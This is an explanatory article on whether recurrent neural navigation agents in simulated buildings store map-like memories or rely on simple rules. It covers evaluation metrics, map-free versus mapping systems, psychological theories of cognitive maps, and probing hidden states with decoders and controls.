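# Do recurrent navigation agents remember places as a map or by simpler rules?

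## What is a recurrent navigation agent, and why ask whether it has a map?

A recurrent navigation agent is a neural network that steers a robot, usually a simulated one, through a building while carrying a memory from each step to the next. The memory is a list of numbers, and the designers don't choose what each number represents. Training adjusts the network until it reaches its goals, and the network learns to use the numbers in whatever way helps it do so. These agents can find their way through houses they have never entered, although they were given no component for drawing or storing a map. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment what the numbers represent. The numbers might encode something like a floor plan, a record of places already visited, or only the few cues needed for a simple rule such as "follow the wall".

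Psychologists have asked a similar question about animals since Edward Tolman wrote about "cognitive maps" in rats in 1948. An artificial agent is in some ways easier to study, because the experimenter can read every number in its memory and choose its senses. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that sense only their own movement, then examined the agents' memories.

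### From observation to action

Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, trained a typical agent in Habitat, a simulator that renders three-dimensional scans of real buildings. The agent has four actions: move forward 25 cm, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, and stop, which signals that it has arrived. At each step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$, made up of a depth image (each pixel gives the distance to the nearest surface), the target's position relative to the agent, and the agent's last action. A convolutional network, a standard design for processing images, first condenses the depth image into a shorter vector.

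The next stage combines the observation with the memory. The agent uses an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), a type of recurrent network that dates from 1997, and its update reads

$$(h_t, c_t) = \mathrm{LSTM}(o_t, (h_{t-1}, c_{t-1})).$$

The pair $(h_t, c_t)$ is the agent's hidden state. The vector $c_t$ does most of the long-term storage, and $h_t$ is the part that the rest of the network gets to see. Inside the LSTM, three "gates", each a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, control what happens to the stored values:

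$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = q_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $g_t$ holds candidate new values. The network computes $g_t$ and the gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $q_t$ from $o_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ at every step. If an entry of $f_t$ stays near 1 while the matching entry of $i_t$ stays near 0, the old value stays almost unchanged, so something that happened at step 20 can still affect the choice at step 400. This agent has two layers of 512 units each, and its hidden state contains 2,048 numbers, counting both $h$ and $c$. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), the other common design, merges $h$ and $c$ into a single vector and uses only two gates.

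A final layer, the policy, turns the LSTM's output into a probability for each of the four actions. The agent takes one of these actions, the simulator moves it and returns the next observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops or runs out of steps. The program clears the hidden state before the next episode.

The agent stores information in two sets of numbers, the weights and the hidden state. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed during a test. The hidden state starts each episode empty and changes at every step. The weights can hold general knowledge about houses, such as that corridors tend to have two parallel walls, but anything the hidden state contains about a particular unfamiliar house must have come from the current episode.

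The agent is trained by reinforcement learning. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely. In *DD-PPO*, the reward at each step is the reduction in the remaining walking distance to the target, in metres, minus 0.01. Moving 25 cm straight along the shortest route earns 0.24, while turning on the spot or pushing against a wall loses 0.01. The agent also receives a bonus at the end, which is larger for more direct routes.

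The simulator computes the reward from walking distance around obstacles, which requires the true layout. Training therefore gives the agent some information about floor plans, because a step toward the target that leads into a dead end lowers its reward. But the agent gets no reward specifically for building a map, and it gets no reward at all during tests.

### Two tasks and one score

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) defined the field's standard tasks in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*. In PointGoal navigation, the agent must reach a point given by coordinates, such as "5 m north and 10 m east of the start". This is trivial in an empty hall, and all of the difficulty comes from walls and furniture. In ObjectGoal navigation, the agent must find any object of a named kind, such as a refrigerator. It isn't told where to look, so it has to search, and knowing that refrigerators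 are usually in kitchens helps. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) settled in *ObjectNav Revisited* that, to succeed, the agent must stop within about a metre of the object's surface, where it can see the object or could see it by turning its camera.

The same design can serve both PointGoal and ObjectGoal tasks. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) trained GRU agents on each task. They gave the PointGoal agents the distance and direction of the target, and the ObjectGoal agents the kind of object to find.

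The usual score is SPL, success weighted by path length, which Anderson's group also proposed. For a single episode, let $S$ be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, $d$ the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and $p$ the distance the agent actually travelled. The episode then scores

$$S \times \frac{d}{\max(d, p)},$$

and SPL is the average of these scores over all episodes.

Suppose the shortest path is 10 m long and the agent reaches the goal after 16 m. The episode scores 10/16 = 0.625. Had the agent stopped in the wrong place, it would have scored zero, however close it came. (Some papers print the same figure as a percentage, 62.5.)

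The appendix of Wijmans and colleagues (2023) misprints "max" as "min" in the formula. With "min", the example above would score 10/10 = 1, as would practically every other successful episode, and SPL would be almost identical to the success rate. The paper reports very different results for the two measures, so the group evidently computed the standard version.

SPL should be reported with the success rate because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds half the time by the shortest routes scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds by routes twice as long as necessary. Batra and colleagues list further weaknesses. Turning on the spot adds nothing to path length, so an agent can look all round a room without lowering its score. Scores from datasets with different typical distances are not comparable. In ObjectGoal, $d$ is the distance to the instance nearest the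 start, so an agent that begins 4 m from one chair but finds another after travelling 16 m scores 0.25, even though it succeeded.

### What the position sensor leaves to memory

Both tasks are partially observable, meaning the agent cannot determine the full state of the world from its current observation. The camera shows only part of one room, and two stretches of corridor can look the same. An agent that reacted only to the current image could not tell whether it had already tried the door on the left.

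Most PointGoal agents in this literature have a simulated sensor called GPS+Compass, which reports the agent's position and heading relative to the start of the episode without error. Real indoor robots have no sensor this accurate. With these readings, the agent can calculate the target's direction at every step by subtraction. It does not need memory to work out where it is, because the sensor replaces path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements.

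The sensor doesn't report the layout of the building. An agent might walk towards its target into a long alcove, meet the back wall and come out again. At the mouth of the alcove, the sensor gives the same position as before, and the target still lies straight ahead through the alcove, so a rule that used only position and target would send the agent back in. To avoid this, the agent has to remember something about the obstacle or its failed attempt. Finding coordinates in the agent's hidden state would reveal little, because every observation already includes them. It would be more interesting to find information about walls, openings and past experience.

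GPS+Compass helps substantially. With it and an ordinary colour camera, the *DD-PPO* agent reached an SPL of 0.929 on validation houses. Without GPS+Compass, Wijmans and colleagues got an SPL of 0 after 100 million training steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

### Robots that build maps and agents that do not

Robotics traditionally splits navigation into working out where the robot is (localization), what is around it (mapping) and which way to go (planning). *Reinforcement Learning as a Robotics-Inspired Framework for Insect Navigation* (Lochner, Honerkamp and colleagues, 2024) explains that a robot can locate itself most easily by landmarks on a map, but needs a good estimate of its own position to draw a coherent map. Methods for simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) therefore solve both problems together. A typical SLAM system produces a grid in which each cell is free or occupied,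 and a planner then searches that grid for a route. An engineer can check the grid against the building. End-to-end agents, which go from sensor readings to actions in one trained network, produce no explicit map to check. If they represent space at all, they do so in hidden layers, in a format determined by training.

In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans and colleagues describe an early comparison on PointGoal that favoured the traditional approach of mapping and planning after 5 million steps of training, and a second that reversed the order after 75 million. They trained their own agents for 2.5 billion steps, or about 80 years of experience at one step per second. Their best agent, equipped with a depth camera and GPS+Compass, succeeded in 99.7% of validation episodes with an SPL of 0.969, and had an SPL of 0.948 on the test set. It had never seen the houses in either set, and SPLs this high leave almost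 no room for wrong turns.

I think the agent's short routes on a first visit are, if anything, evidence against its having a very good map. The agent picks its route before it has seen most of the building, so a stored plan of that building cannot explain why the route is so short.

 

Wijmans and colleagues suggest that the agent exploits regularities in how people lay out homes and offices. They tested this with an agent that had GPS+Compass but no camera, though they acknowledge the test is imperfect. This agent managed short trips, which mostly require turning to face the target and walking straight. On trips of 20 to 25 m, its SPL fell to 0.3, compared with 0.95 for the agent with a depth camera. Regular layouts explain part of the success on short routes, but on long routes the agent gets most of what it needs from the camera.

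In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) dropped the generous assumption of a perfect position sensor and added noise to the camera and to the robot's movements. Early attempts to use the 2019 method under these conditions had succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. Partsey's group kept the LSTM policy but replaced GPS+Compass with a separate network for visual odometry, which compares two successive camera frames to estimate how far the robot has moved and turned. This estimate is used to update the target's relative position. The group trained the policy with true positions on the Gibson collection of scanned buildings, then tested it on Gibson and on a second collection, Matterport3D. The figures below are percentages from the noisy setting.

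| Navigator | Source of position | Gibson: success / SPL | Matterport3D: success / SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with the true map | Simulator | 98.6 / 84.5 | 98.7 / 85.4 |
| Learned agent without a map | Simulator | 99.8 / 79.8 | 94.4 / 71.8 |
| Learned agent without a map | Visual odometry | 96.0 / 76.6 | 79.4 / 60.9 |

Even a planner with the true map stays well short of 100% SPL, because noisy movements push the robot off the ideal line. Compared with that planner, the map-free agent does well on Gibson when it is given its true position. The large drop in performance on Matterport3D appears when the agent has to estimate its position, so its weakness is more in localization than in route-finding. In the 2021 Habitat Challenge, a public competition, the full system reached 94% success and 74% SPL, while an entry built on SLAM reached 65% and 47%. In a trial on a real robot, only one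 of nine episodes succeeded (11%), though the robot covered 92% of the distance to the goal on average.

Partsey and colleagues count this as evidence that navigation does not require an explicit map, and it is good evidence that an agent can make trips of this length without one. They leave open the possibility that a robot needs a map indirectly, because it needs a position estimate to navigate and may need a map to keep that estimate accurate over long periods.

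Neither design has displaced the other since those results. On a standard ObjectGoal test, *Beyond Spatial Benchmarks* (2026) reports 77.4% success and 35.4% SPL for a model that acts without an explicit map, graph or plan, and notes that systems of both kinds score higher on some measures. *Dynamic Topology Awareness* (2026) reports that a planner with an explicit graph of places clearly outperforms a map-free model at following route instructions. *CompassNav* (2025), however, stresses that sensor noise and drifting position estimates corrupt explicit maps on real robots.

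Contests of this kind compare designs but do not show what the hidden state contains. In a footnote, Partsey and colleagues distinguish explicit mapping mechanisms, which engineers design, from implicit spatial understanding, which may emerge from training. An agent without a mapping module could therefore still keep a map in its hidden state. Wijmans and colleagues argued in 2023 that if it does, the success of "map-free" agents is not surprising, since they would be doing roughly what classical robots do, in their own format. The regularities of ordinary floor plans, together with a good camera, could also explain the same scores, and we cannot tell from a success rate or an SPL which explanation is right.

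## What could its memory hold, and what would each possibility predict?

The question of whether an agent has "an explicit map or an emergent heuristic" mixes two separate distinctions. Maps and heuristics differ in content, meaning what the hidden state represents. Whether that content is explicit or implicit is a matter of form, which depends on how much work the agent must do before it can use the information. "Emergent" means only that training produced something no designer put in, so it describes neither content nor form, and a map can be emergent just as a heuristic can.

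A SLAM system has a map because engineers programmed it to build one. Engineers also designed the Bug algorithm, a planning heuristic from the 1980s in which a robot heads straight for its target and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall until it gets around it. In their 2023 paper, Wijmans and colleagues call both the wall-following of their trained agents and the maps they report in the agents' memories "emergent".

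"Explicit" also has two uses. Roboticists call a map explicit when they have built a component to hold it. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, instead tied the word to how immediately a system can use the information, so explicitness depends on how much computation the system needs to extract it. Suppose an agent stores a list of every move it has made. The list determines the agent's position exactly, but the agent has to add up the moves to find it. If the agent stores two coordinates instead, it can use the position directly. In Kirsh's sense, the position is explicit in the coordinates and implicit in the list, and it becomes more implicit as the list grows because the agent has more moves to add.

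Explicitness in this sense comes in degrees and depends on the system extracting the information. A fact that a large separate network can compute from the hidden state may be useless to the agent, whose own policy layer is small. *Functional Considerations in Animal Navigation* similarly argues that how an animal reads out a representation matters as much as the kind of representation it has. It also rejects the division of navigators into simple associative systems and complex mapping systems, and finds a spectrum instead.

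### Rival definitions of a cognitive map

Psychologists have never agreed on what counts as a cognitive map. Tolman meant a representation of routes, paths and relations in the environment that an animal uses to decide where to go. He considered the main sign of one to be a novel shortcut, a direct path between two places that the animal had never taken. Part of his evidence came from a "sunburst" maze, which replaced the rats' familiar roundabout route with many paths radiating from one point. According to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, textbooks often present the maze result as final because they leave out the follow-up studies. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that later psychologists distorted Tolman's 1948 article by reading it as a theory of inner representations.

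John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel developed the idea in a 1978 book that contrasted maps with routes. An animal following a route moves from one landmark to the next in a fixed order. This is quick and needs little information, but it fails if a few landmarks disappear. A map holds far more information and takes longer to use, but it still works when some landmarks disappear, and it lets the animal reach its goal by different paths. Charles Gallistel later proposed a much broader definition, in which a cognitive map is any record of geometric relations in the environment that an animal uses to plan its movements. By that definition, even a remembered route counts as a map, so almost any experiment would find one.

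Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for a spatial representation of the environment that enables intelligent behaviour such as taking shortcuts, which is close to Tolman's usage. In an appendix they concede that their findings do not fully meet O'Keefe and Nadel's definition, which they take to include two further conditions. The first ties the map to place cells and grid cells, neurons whose firing depends on the animal's location. An LSTM has no such neurons, although its units might behave like them. The second, which is harder for these agents to meet, is that a navigator with a cognitive map must be able to reach a goal from any starting point without being told where it is starting. GPS+Compass gives the agent its position at every step, so the experiments never required it to work out where it was on a map.

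### Why a shortcut does not prove a map

If shortcuts are the main evidence for a map, it matters whether anything simpler can produce them. In *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?*, Bennett (1996) listed three simpler explanations that an experimenter has to rule out. The animal may have taken the path before, which is hard to exclude in the wild. It may have used path integration, which gives it a straight line home without remembering landmarks. Or it may have recognised familiar landmarks from a new angle and walked towards them.

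An animal can take a new shortcut without a map if it can see a familiar landmark near its goal. Suppose honeybees know two feeding sites, one at each tip of a V, and fly directly from one to the other for the first time. If they can see a familiar tree near the second site, they can fly to the tree and then find the food in their usual way. Bennett raised the same objection to a well-known 1973 experiment by Emil Menzel, who carried chimpanzees round an enclosure while an experimenter hid food. The chimpanzees later took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the experimenter's path, but they already knew the enclosure and could have walked towards landmarks near each hiding place.

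Bennett found no study of any animal, including humans, that had ruled out both path integration and familiar landmarks as explanations, and he recommended dropping the term "cognitive map". Researchers still use the term and argue about which animals have such a map, especially insects. Checking for these simpler explanations is also useful when assessing claims about artificial agents, some of which also rely on shortcuts as evidence.

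In a simulator, the experimenter can use a complete log of where the agent has been to check whether a path is new. An agent without a camera cannot recognise a landmark from a distance. Path integration is harder to exclude, because the GPS+Compass sensor already gives the agent its position. An agent that remembers only the coordinates of a place can use these readings to take a shortcut to it across open ground, but coordinates contain no information about walls. A shortcut that avoids obstacles is therefore better evidence of a map than a straight line across an empty room.

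### Graphs, between routes and maps

The memory could also hold a graph, an idea from research on human navigation. A graph is more flexible than a route and needs less information than a metric map. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, distinguish two kinds. A purely topological graph records places and the paths that connect them. A labelled graph adds rough local measurements, such as the length of a path or the angle at a junction. These measurements need not be consistent across the whole environment, whereas a metric map puts every place into one coordinate system.

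People who had learned only routes would never take a new path. People with a topological graph could combine known paths in new ways, but they would have no reason to prefer the shorter of two paths that pass through the same number of junctions. A labelled graph would give them a reason to prefer the shorter path, and a metric map would also let them walk accurate straight lines between places they had visited.

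Chrastil and Warren had 32 people wear a headset and walk through a virtual hedge maze of 11 by 12 m. After exploring freely for ten minutes, they had to walk from one object to another by the shortest route, and in 40% of trials a barrier blocked a shortest path. They found the right object in 53.3% of ordinary trials and 59.8% of blocked ones, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Of the successful paths, 62.6% in ordinary trials and 90.1% in blocked trials were new. In failed ordinary trials, 73.0% of the paths were also new, so novelty alone is weak evidence. But people who knew only fixed routes could not have reached the right object so often by new paths. The participants also tended to choose the shorter of two paths with equally many junctions, which supports a labelled graph over a purely topological one.

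The evidence against a metric map came from an earlier experiment in the same maze. Chrastil and Warren asked people to walk straight from one object to another, and the directions people took were off by about 70 degrees on average, compared with the 90 degrees expected from guessing. About 12% of participants had errors of only around 20 degrees, so some people may have learned an approximate map.

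*Metric information in cognitive maps* describes a more direct test that William Warren and others ran in 2017. They added two invisible "wormholes" to a virtual maze, which instantly moved people elsewhere in it and turned them by 90 degrees. A graph can easily include these connections, but no consistent flat map can, so people who rely on such a map should have trouble learning the maze. The participants found their way about as well as people in a normal maze, and only one of fifty noticed anything odd. Warren's group took this as support for graphs.

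The findings that McAvan and McNamara (2026) review in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* suggest, by contrast, that people may impose a consistent map even where none fits. After walking a virtual corridor that should have crossed itself but did not, people pointed back to the start as if they had stretched or shrunk parts of the corridor to form an ordinary layout. People who explored curved virtual spaces often pointed as if the spaces were flat.

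A labelled graph and a metric map can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* notes that the measurements in a labelled graph can become so accurate that it gives the same results as a metric map on a task such as pointing. The two are probably even harder to distinguish in an agent with GPS+Compass, because it can label every remembered place with coordinates from a single system, so its memory need not contain the local inconsistencies that would reveal a graph.

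### Three sides of a room

In *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience*, Parra-Barrero et al. (2023) argue that navigation involves more distinct processes than researchers usually recognise, and that this leads to experiments too simple to separate them. A small example shows how much the possibilities differ. An empty square room has sides of 4 m, with its south-west corner, A, at (0, 0) and the others at B (0, 4), C (4, 4) and D (4, 0). An agent starts at A and walks 12 m along the walls, through B and C to D. It has no GPS+Compass, but its camera shows along the way that the rest of the floor is clear. At D, its memory might hold any of the following.

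- A metric map: the positions of all four walls and of the clear floor between them, including floor it has not walked on. *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals* describes how a navigator could build one, by combining path integration with the distances and directions of the surfaces it perceives. An agent that puts itself at (0, 4) and sees a wall 4 m to the east can place that wall at $x = 4$.
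- A topological graph: the four corners and the links A–B, B–C and C–D, plus D–A, because the agent can see A from D.
- A visit history: the set of points along the three sides where it has been. The agent can infer that these points are free, but the history contains nothing about the rest of the floor.
- Local reachability: which spots within, say, 2 m of its present position it can get to.
- A remembered route: "forward 4 m, turn right, forward 4 m, turn right, forward 4 m".
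- A path-integration vector: the sum of its movements, $(0, 4) + (4, 0) + (0, -4) = (4, 0)$. Reversing the sign gives the way home, 4 m due west.
- Nothing about this room, because it uses a reactive rule, "keep the wall on your left", which is stored in its weights.

The agent now faces four tests. First, it must return from D to A. Second, it must cross from W, the middle of the west side, to E, the middle of the east side. Third, it must go from D to (3, 1), a point it has never visited. Fourth, it must get from B to C after the experimenter adds a screen that extends 1 m into the room from the middle of the north wall. The experimenter gives every goal as coordinates relative to A, and adds a picture if the agent has already visited the goal. The table shows what each kind of memory predicts if the agent relies on that memory alone.

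| Memory | Return: D to A | Unvisited middle: W to E | New goal: D to (3, 1) | New screen: B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric map | Straight, 4 m | Straight across, 4 m | Straight, 1.4 m | Round the end of the screen, 4.5 m |
| Topological graph | Along the fourth side, 4 m | Round by the corners, 8 m | Has to search, as the graph has no coordinates | Back through A and D, 12 m |
| Visit history | Retraces its track, 12 m | Follows its track, 8 m | Can tell only that the spot is new | Can tell only which ground is untried |
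| Local reachability | No help, A is too far away | First 2 m are open, but no direction | Spot is open, but no direction | Can avoid the screen, but has no direction |
| Remembered route | At best reverses it, 12 m | Follows it, 8 m | No help | Stops at the screen |
| Path-integration vector | Straight, 4 m | Straight across, 4 m | Straight, 1.4 m | Runs into the screen |
| Wall on the left | Along the fourth side, 4 m, with no cue to stop | Round by the walls, 8 m | Misses it | Follows the screen's edge, 6 m |

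The return to A is a poor test because a metric map, a graph, a vector and a wall-following rule all predict the same 4 m walk along a side the agent has never used, and the rule needs no memory of the room. A walk across the middle would distinguish a map from a graph or the rule, but not from a vector, because an agent with only a vector would set off in a straight line whether or not the middle was clear. A successful crossing wouldn't be conclusive either, because the agent's weights might contain the general knowledge that the middle of a room is usually clear. The experimenter could deal with both problems by putting a table in the middle before the first walk, then removing the camera before the test. An agent with a map would steer round the table before touching it.

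The screen tests how well a memory copes with change. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish a model of the environment, with which an agent can work out the consequences of an action, from stored predictions, which give it the answers in advance. When someone blocks a passage, a model needs only a local correction, while many stored predictions become wrong at once. Between a full model and stored estimates of reward lies the successor representation, which records how much time the agent can expect to spend in each place:

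$$M(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{1}(s_{t+1} = s') \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

Here $s$ is the present place, $s'$ is a possible future one, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later visits less weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the agent is at $s'$ and 0 otherwise. If the agent always walks from A through B and C to D, and each link takes one step, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the entries from A are 1 to B, 0.9 to C and 0.81 to D. Closing the link from B to C removes only that link from a graph, but it makes four of the six non-zero entries in $M$ wrong: A to C, A to D, B to C and B to D. An agent with such a memory could adapt quickly to a new goal among these places and still do badly when a passage closes.

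The table treats each kind of memory separately, but an agent can have several at once. Chrastil and Warren describe a hierarchy in which anyone with a complete metric map also has the graph and the routes, so finding a route in memory does not rule out a map. Simpler memories can also mimic a map when combined. A path-integration vector gives the direction to the goal and local reachability shows which nearby spots are open, and together they predict nearly the same paths as the metric map in all four tests. An agent with GPS+Compass and a depth camera gets both kinds of information from its sensors and could pass every test in this room without remembering anything. Showing that such an agent has a map would require a harder building, such as one with a dead end so deep that the agent cannot see the back wall from the entrance. After one visit, an agent with a map would walk past the dead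 end.

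## How do researchers read a hidden state, and what can mislead them?

Researchers can test for a map by watching how an agent behaves at a dead end deep enough to hide its back wall. They can also examine the agent's memory itself by training a decoder, a separate model that takes the agent's hidden state and predicts a fact about the world, such as whether there is a wall on the agent's left. If the decoder predicts well in buildings that are new to it, the hidden state probably contains information related to that fact. It is harder to find out what form the information takes and whether the agent uses it.

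Much of the method for reading hidden states comes from research on language networks. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of such studies between 2016 and 2019 that produced a rich catalogue of the information present in networks. They caution that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of that information.

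### Training a decoder

The experimenter runs a trained agent through many episodes with its weights fixed. At each step, or at a sample of steps, a program saves the hidden state and the fact of interest, which it reads from the simulator and never passes to the agent. In the agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained to sense only their own movement, the hidden state has 3,072 numbers, an $h$ and a $c$ value for each of the 512 units in three LSTM layers. The experimenter fits the decoder to the pairs from one set of buildings, adjusting its parameters until its predictions come close to the recorded facts, and then scores it on pairs from other buildings.

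The test buildings have to be new because a decoder that had trained on a building might recognise it and reproduce its layout from the training labels. Splitting the data at random by step would be worse, because the hidden states at steps 200 and 201 are nearly identical and the test set would contain near-copies of the training examples. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced the same problem with the states a language model produces while writing out its reasoning. They put all the states from one question in either the training set or the test set, so they never tested a decoder on a chain of reasoning it had trained on.

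Similar neighbouring states also reduce the amount of independent evidence in a dataset. Dwivedi and colleagues trained their decoders on about 28,000 steps, but these came from 59 paths of about 480 steps each, so they provide much less evidence than 28,000 unrelated steps would.

The choice of path also affects what a decoder can learn. Skilled agents rarely bump into things or return to the same spot, and a decoder cannot learn to detect events that hardly ever happen. Dwivedi's group therefore made every network follow the same kind of path, steered by a person to include deliberate collisions and returns. This gave them plenty of examples and a fair comparison between networks. But an agent's hidden state on a path it would never choose may differ from its hidden state on its own paths.

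### How powerful should the decoder be?

The simplest decoder is linear. For a yes-or-no fact, it computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top s + b),$$

where $s$ is the hidden state, $w$ contains one weight for each number in it, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. A linear decoder cannot detect a fact that depends on a combination of units, such as one that holds when exactly one of two units is active. Its simplicity is also its advantage. The agent's policy layer is close to linear too, so it could directly use whatever a linear decoder finds in the recurrent network's output.

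Gradient-boosted trees are more flexible. Each tree sorts examples by a series of thresholds on single units ("is unit 40 above 0.3?"), and each new tree corrects the earlier trees' errors. Dwivedi and colleagues chose them because they do not assume a linear relation and because a method called SHAP can calculate exactly how much each unit contributes to their predictions. Deep networks are even more flexible. Wijmans and colleagues used one to expand the 3,072 numbers into a floor plan of 96 by 96 cells.

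A powerful decoder may compute things that the agent never computed. If the hidden state held only a list of moves, for example, a deep decoder could learn to add them up. It could also learn from its training labels what houses usually look like. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that if a representation preserves its input completely, a sufficiently powerful decoder with enough data can learn any task from it.

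Information theory makes a related point. The agent computes its hidden state $s_t$ from its observations $o_1, \dots, o_t$, so for any fact $y$ about the building,

$$I(s_t; y) \le I(o_1, \dots, o_t; y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The hidden state can never contain more information about the building than the full record of sensor readings. An experimenter can learn how much of that information the agent kept and how easy it is to extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear decoder can extract it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. If a linear decoder fails, the hidden state may still contain the information.

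The choice of decoder can greatly affect the result. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes written as text. The model is a transformer and has no recurrent hidden state, so they trained decoders on activations from a middle layer. Each decoder received the activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell was a wall, open floor, the agent, the goal or padding outside the maze. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear decoder labelled 39.1% of cells correctly, while a small neural network labelled 75.7%.

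Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the maze non-linearly, but the way they presented the coordinates could produce much of the gap between the linear and non-linear decoders. A linear decoder adds a contribution from the activations to a contribution from the coordinates, so a change in the activations shifts the score for "wall" by the same amount in every cell. For any one maze, the decoder can therefore only separate "wall" from "open" with a straight line. It could not reproduce a scattered set of walls even if the model had one unit per cell that was active only when that cell was a wall. A separate linear decoder for each cell would be a fairer test.

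The neural network's map was also coarse. It usually marked the agent and the goal, but it also marked several neighbouring cells and was less reliable on walls. The locations of the agent and goal, with only rough information about the walls, are closer to a direction of travel than to a metric map. The model also had the complete maze in its prompt, so the result shows what it retained from a map it was given, whereas a recurrent agent in an unfamiliar house has to work out the layout itself.

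In the same study, Arghal and colleagues checked whether their decoders were solving the maze themselves. They trained decoders with one, two and four layers to predict the model's next ten moves. If the decoders were working out the route, the larger ones should have done consistently better, but the two-layer decoder did best overall. Using activations from after the model's reasoning, it predicted the next move correctly in 66.5% of cases, compared with 50.6% for the one-layer decoder. This suggests that the decoders weren't solving the maze, but it isn't decisive. The group had only 3,000 training trajectories, so the four-layer decoder may have done worse because it overfit.

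### What each control excludes

A decoder's score means little without a comparison. Each control below changes one part of the analysis and rules out a different explanation if the original decoder does clearly better.

| Control | What the decoder gets | Explanation it excludes | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | States of an untrained network of the same design on the same paths | Any network of this design would carry the information | Training only made the network retain its inputs for longer |
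| Another trajectory | A hidden state from a different episode | The decoder learned only what is typical of all episodes | The fact is visible in the current readings |
| Raw inputs only | The current observation, without the hidden state | The fact needs no memory | Readings from a few steps ago, or a clock |
| Elapsed time only | The number of steps so far | The hidden state works only as a clock | Another quantity that grows, such as distance travelled |
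| Arbitrary labels | The real hidden states, with labels from a random but fixed table | The decoder could learn any labels equally well | Information that merely correlates with the fact |

The random-weights control is a weak test when the question concerns long-term memory. In an untrained LSTM, the gates that preserve old values are often near 0.5, so an old value halves at each step and only about 0.1% of it remains after ten steps. A trained network will easily beat this control on any fact that depends on the distant past, even if it has only learned to keep its raw inputs.

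Wijmans and colleagues tested a decoder that estimates an agent's past positions from its hidden state by giving it states from other trajectories. For positions 100 steps in the past, the decoder was off by 1.0 m on average with the correct hidden state and by 3.2 m with a mismatched one, so general habits of movement cannot explain its accuracy. An experimenter can also keep the elapsed time the same by taking the mismatched state from the same step number.

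Comparing decoding from the hidden state with decoding from the raw inputs helps researchers identify facts that can be decoded without memory. For example, an agent that has just turned on the spot is in the same place as one step earlier, so a decoder for "has the agent been here before?" can get many steps right from the last action alone.

Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks for decoders trained on ELMo, a language network from 2018. The decoders had to predict a word's part of speech. For the control, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a decoder could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear decoder scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural-network decoder scored 97.3% and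 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its high score on the real task is poor evidence about what ELMo encodes, because it does almost as well on tags with no linguistic meaning. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6% and left the real score almost unchanged at 97.2%.

Later papers question what this control shows and when it is needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to such a task is a lookup table, so the control measures a narrow ability, memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the arbitrary labels fell substantially when an untrained network replaced the trained one, so the score depends on the representation as well as the decoder. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that the control is unnecessary when every test item is new, because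 memorising the training items cannot help.

In navigation, too, if an experimenter gave every spot in every building a random label, no decoder could do better than chance in new buildings, so the control would always look reassuring. The labels would have to be tied to something that recurs across buildings, such as positions relative to the start. A decoder that can learn a random table of positions can also learn that spots near the start are often free, without any information about the particular building.

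### How a clock can look like a memory of places

Controlling for elapsed time matters most when researchers decode visit history. An agent rarely revisits places early in an episode because it has been to so few, but later it has many to return to. A decoder would therefore have some success at predicting revisits even if the hidden state tracked only elapsed time.

Researchers often evaluate such a decoder by its ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the decoder gives a randomly chosen revisit a higher score than a randomly chosen first visit, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

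Suppose 10 of 100 early steps are revisits, and 60 of 100 late steps. A decoder that knows only "early" or "late" gives every late step the higher score. There are 70 revisits and 130 first visits, which make 70 × 130 = 9,100 pairs. The revisit scores higher in the 60 × 90 = 5,400 pairs that match a late revisit with an early first visit. The two tie in 60 × 40 + 10 × 90 = 3,300 pairs, and the revisit scores lower in the other 400. The result is

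$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{5400 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3300}{9100} \approx 0.77.$$

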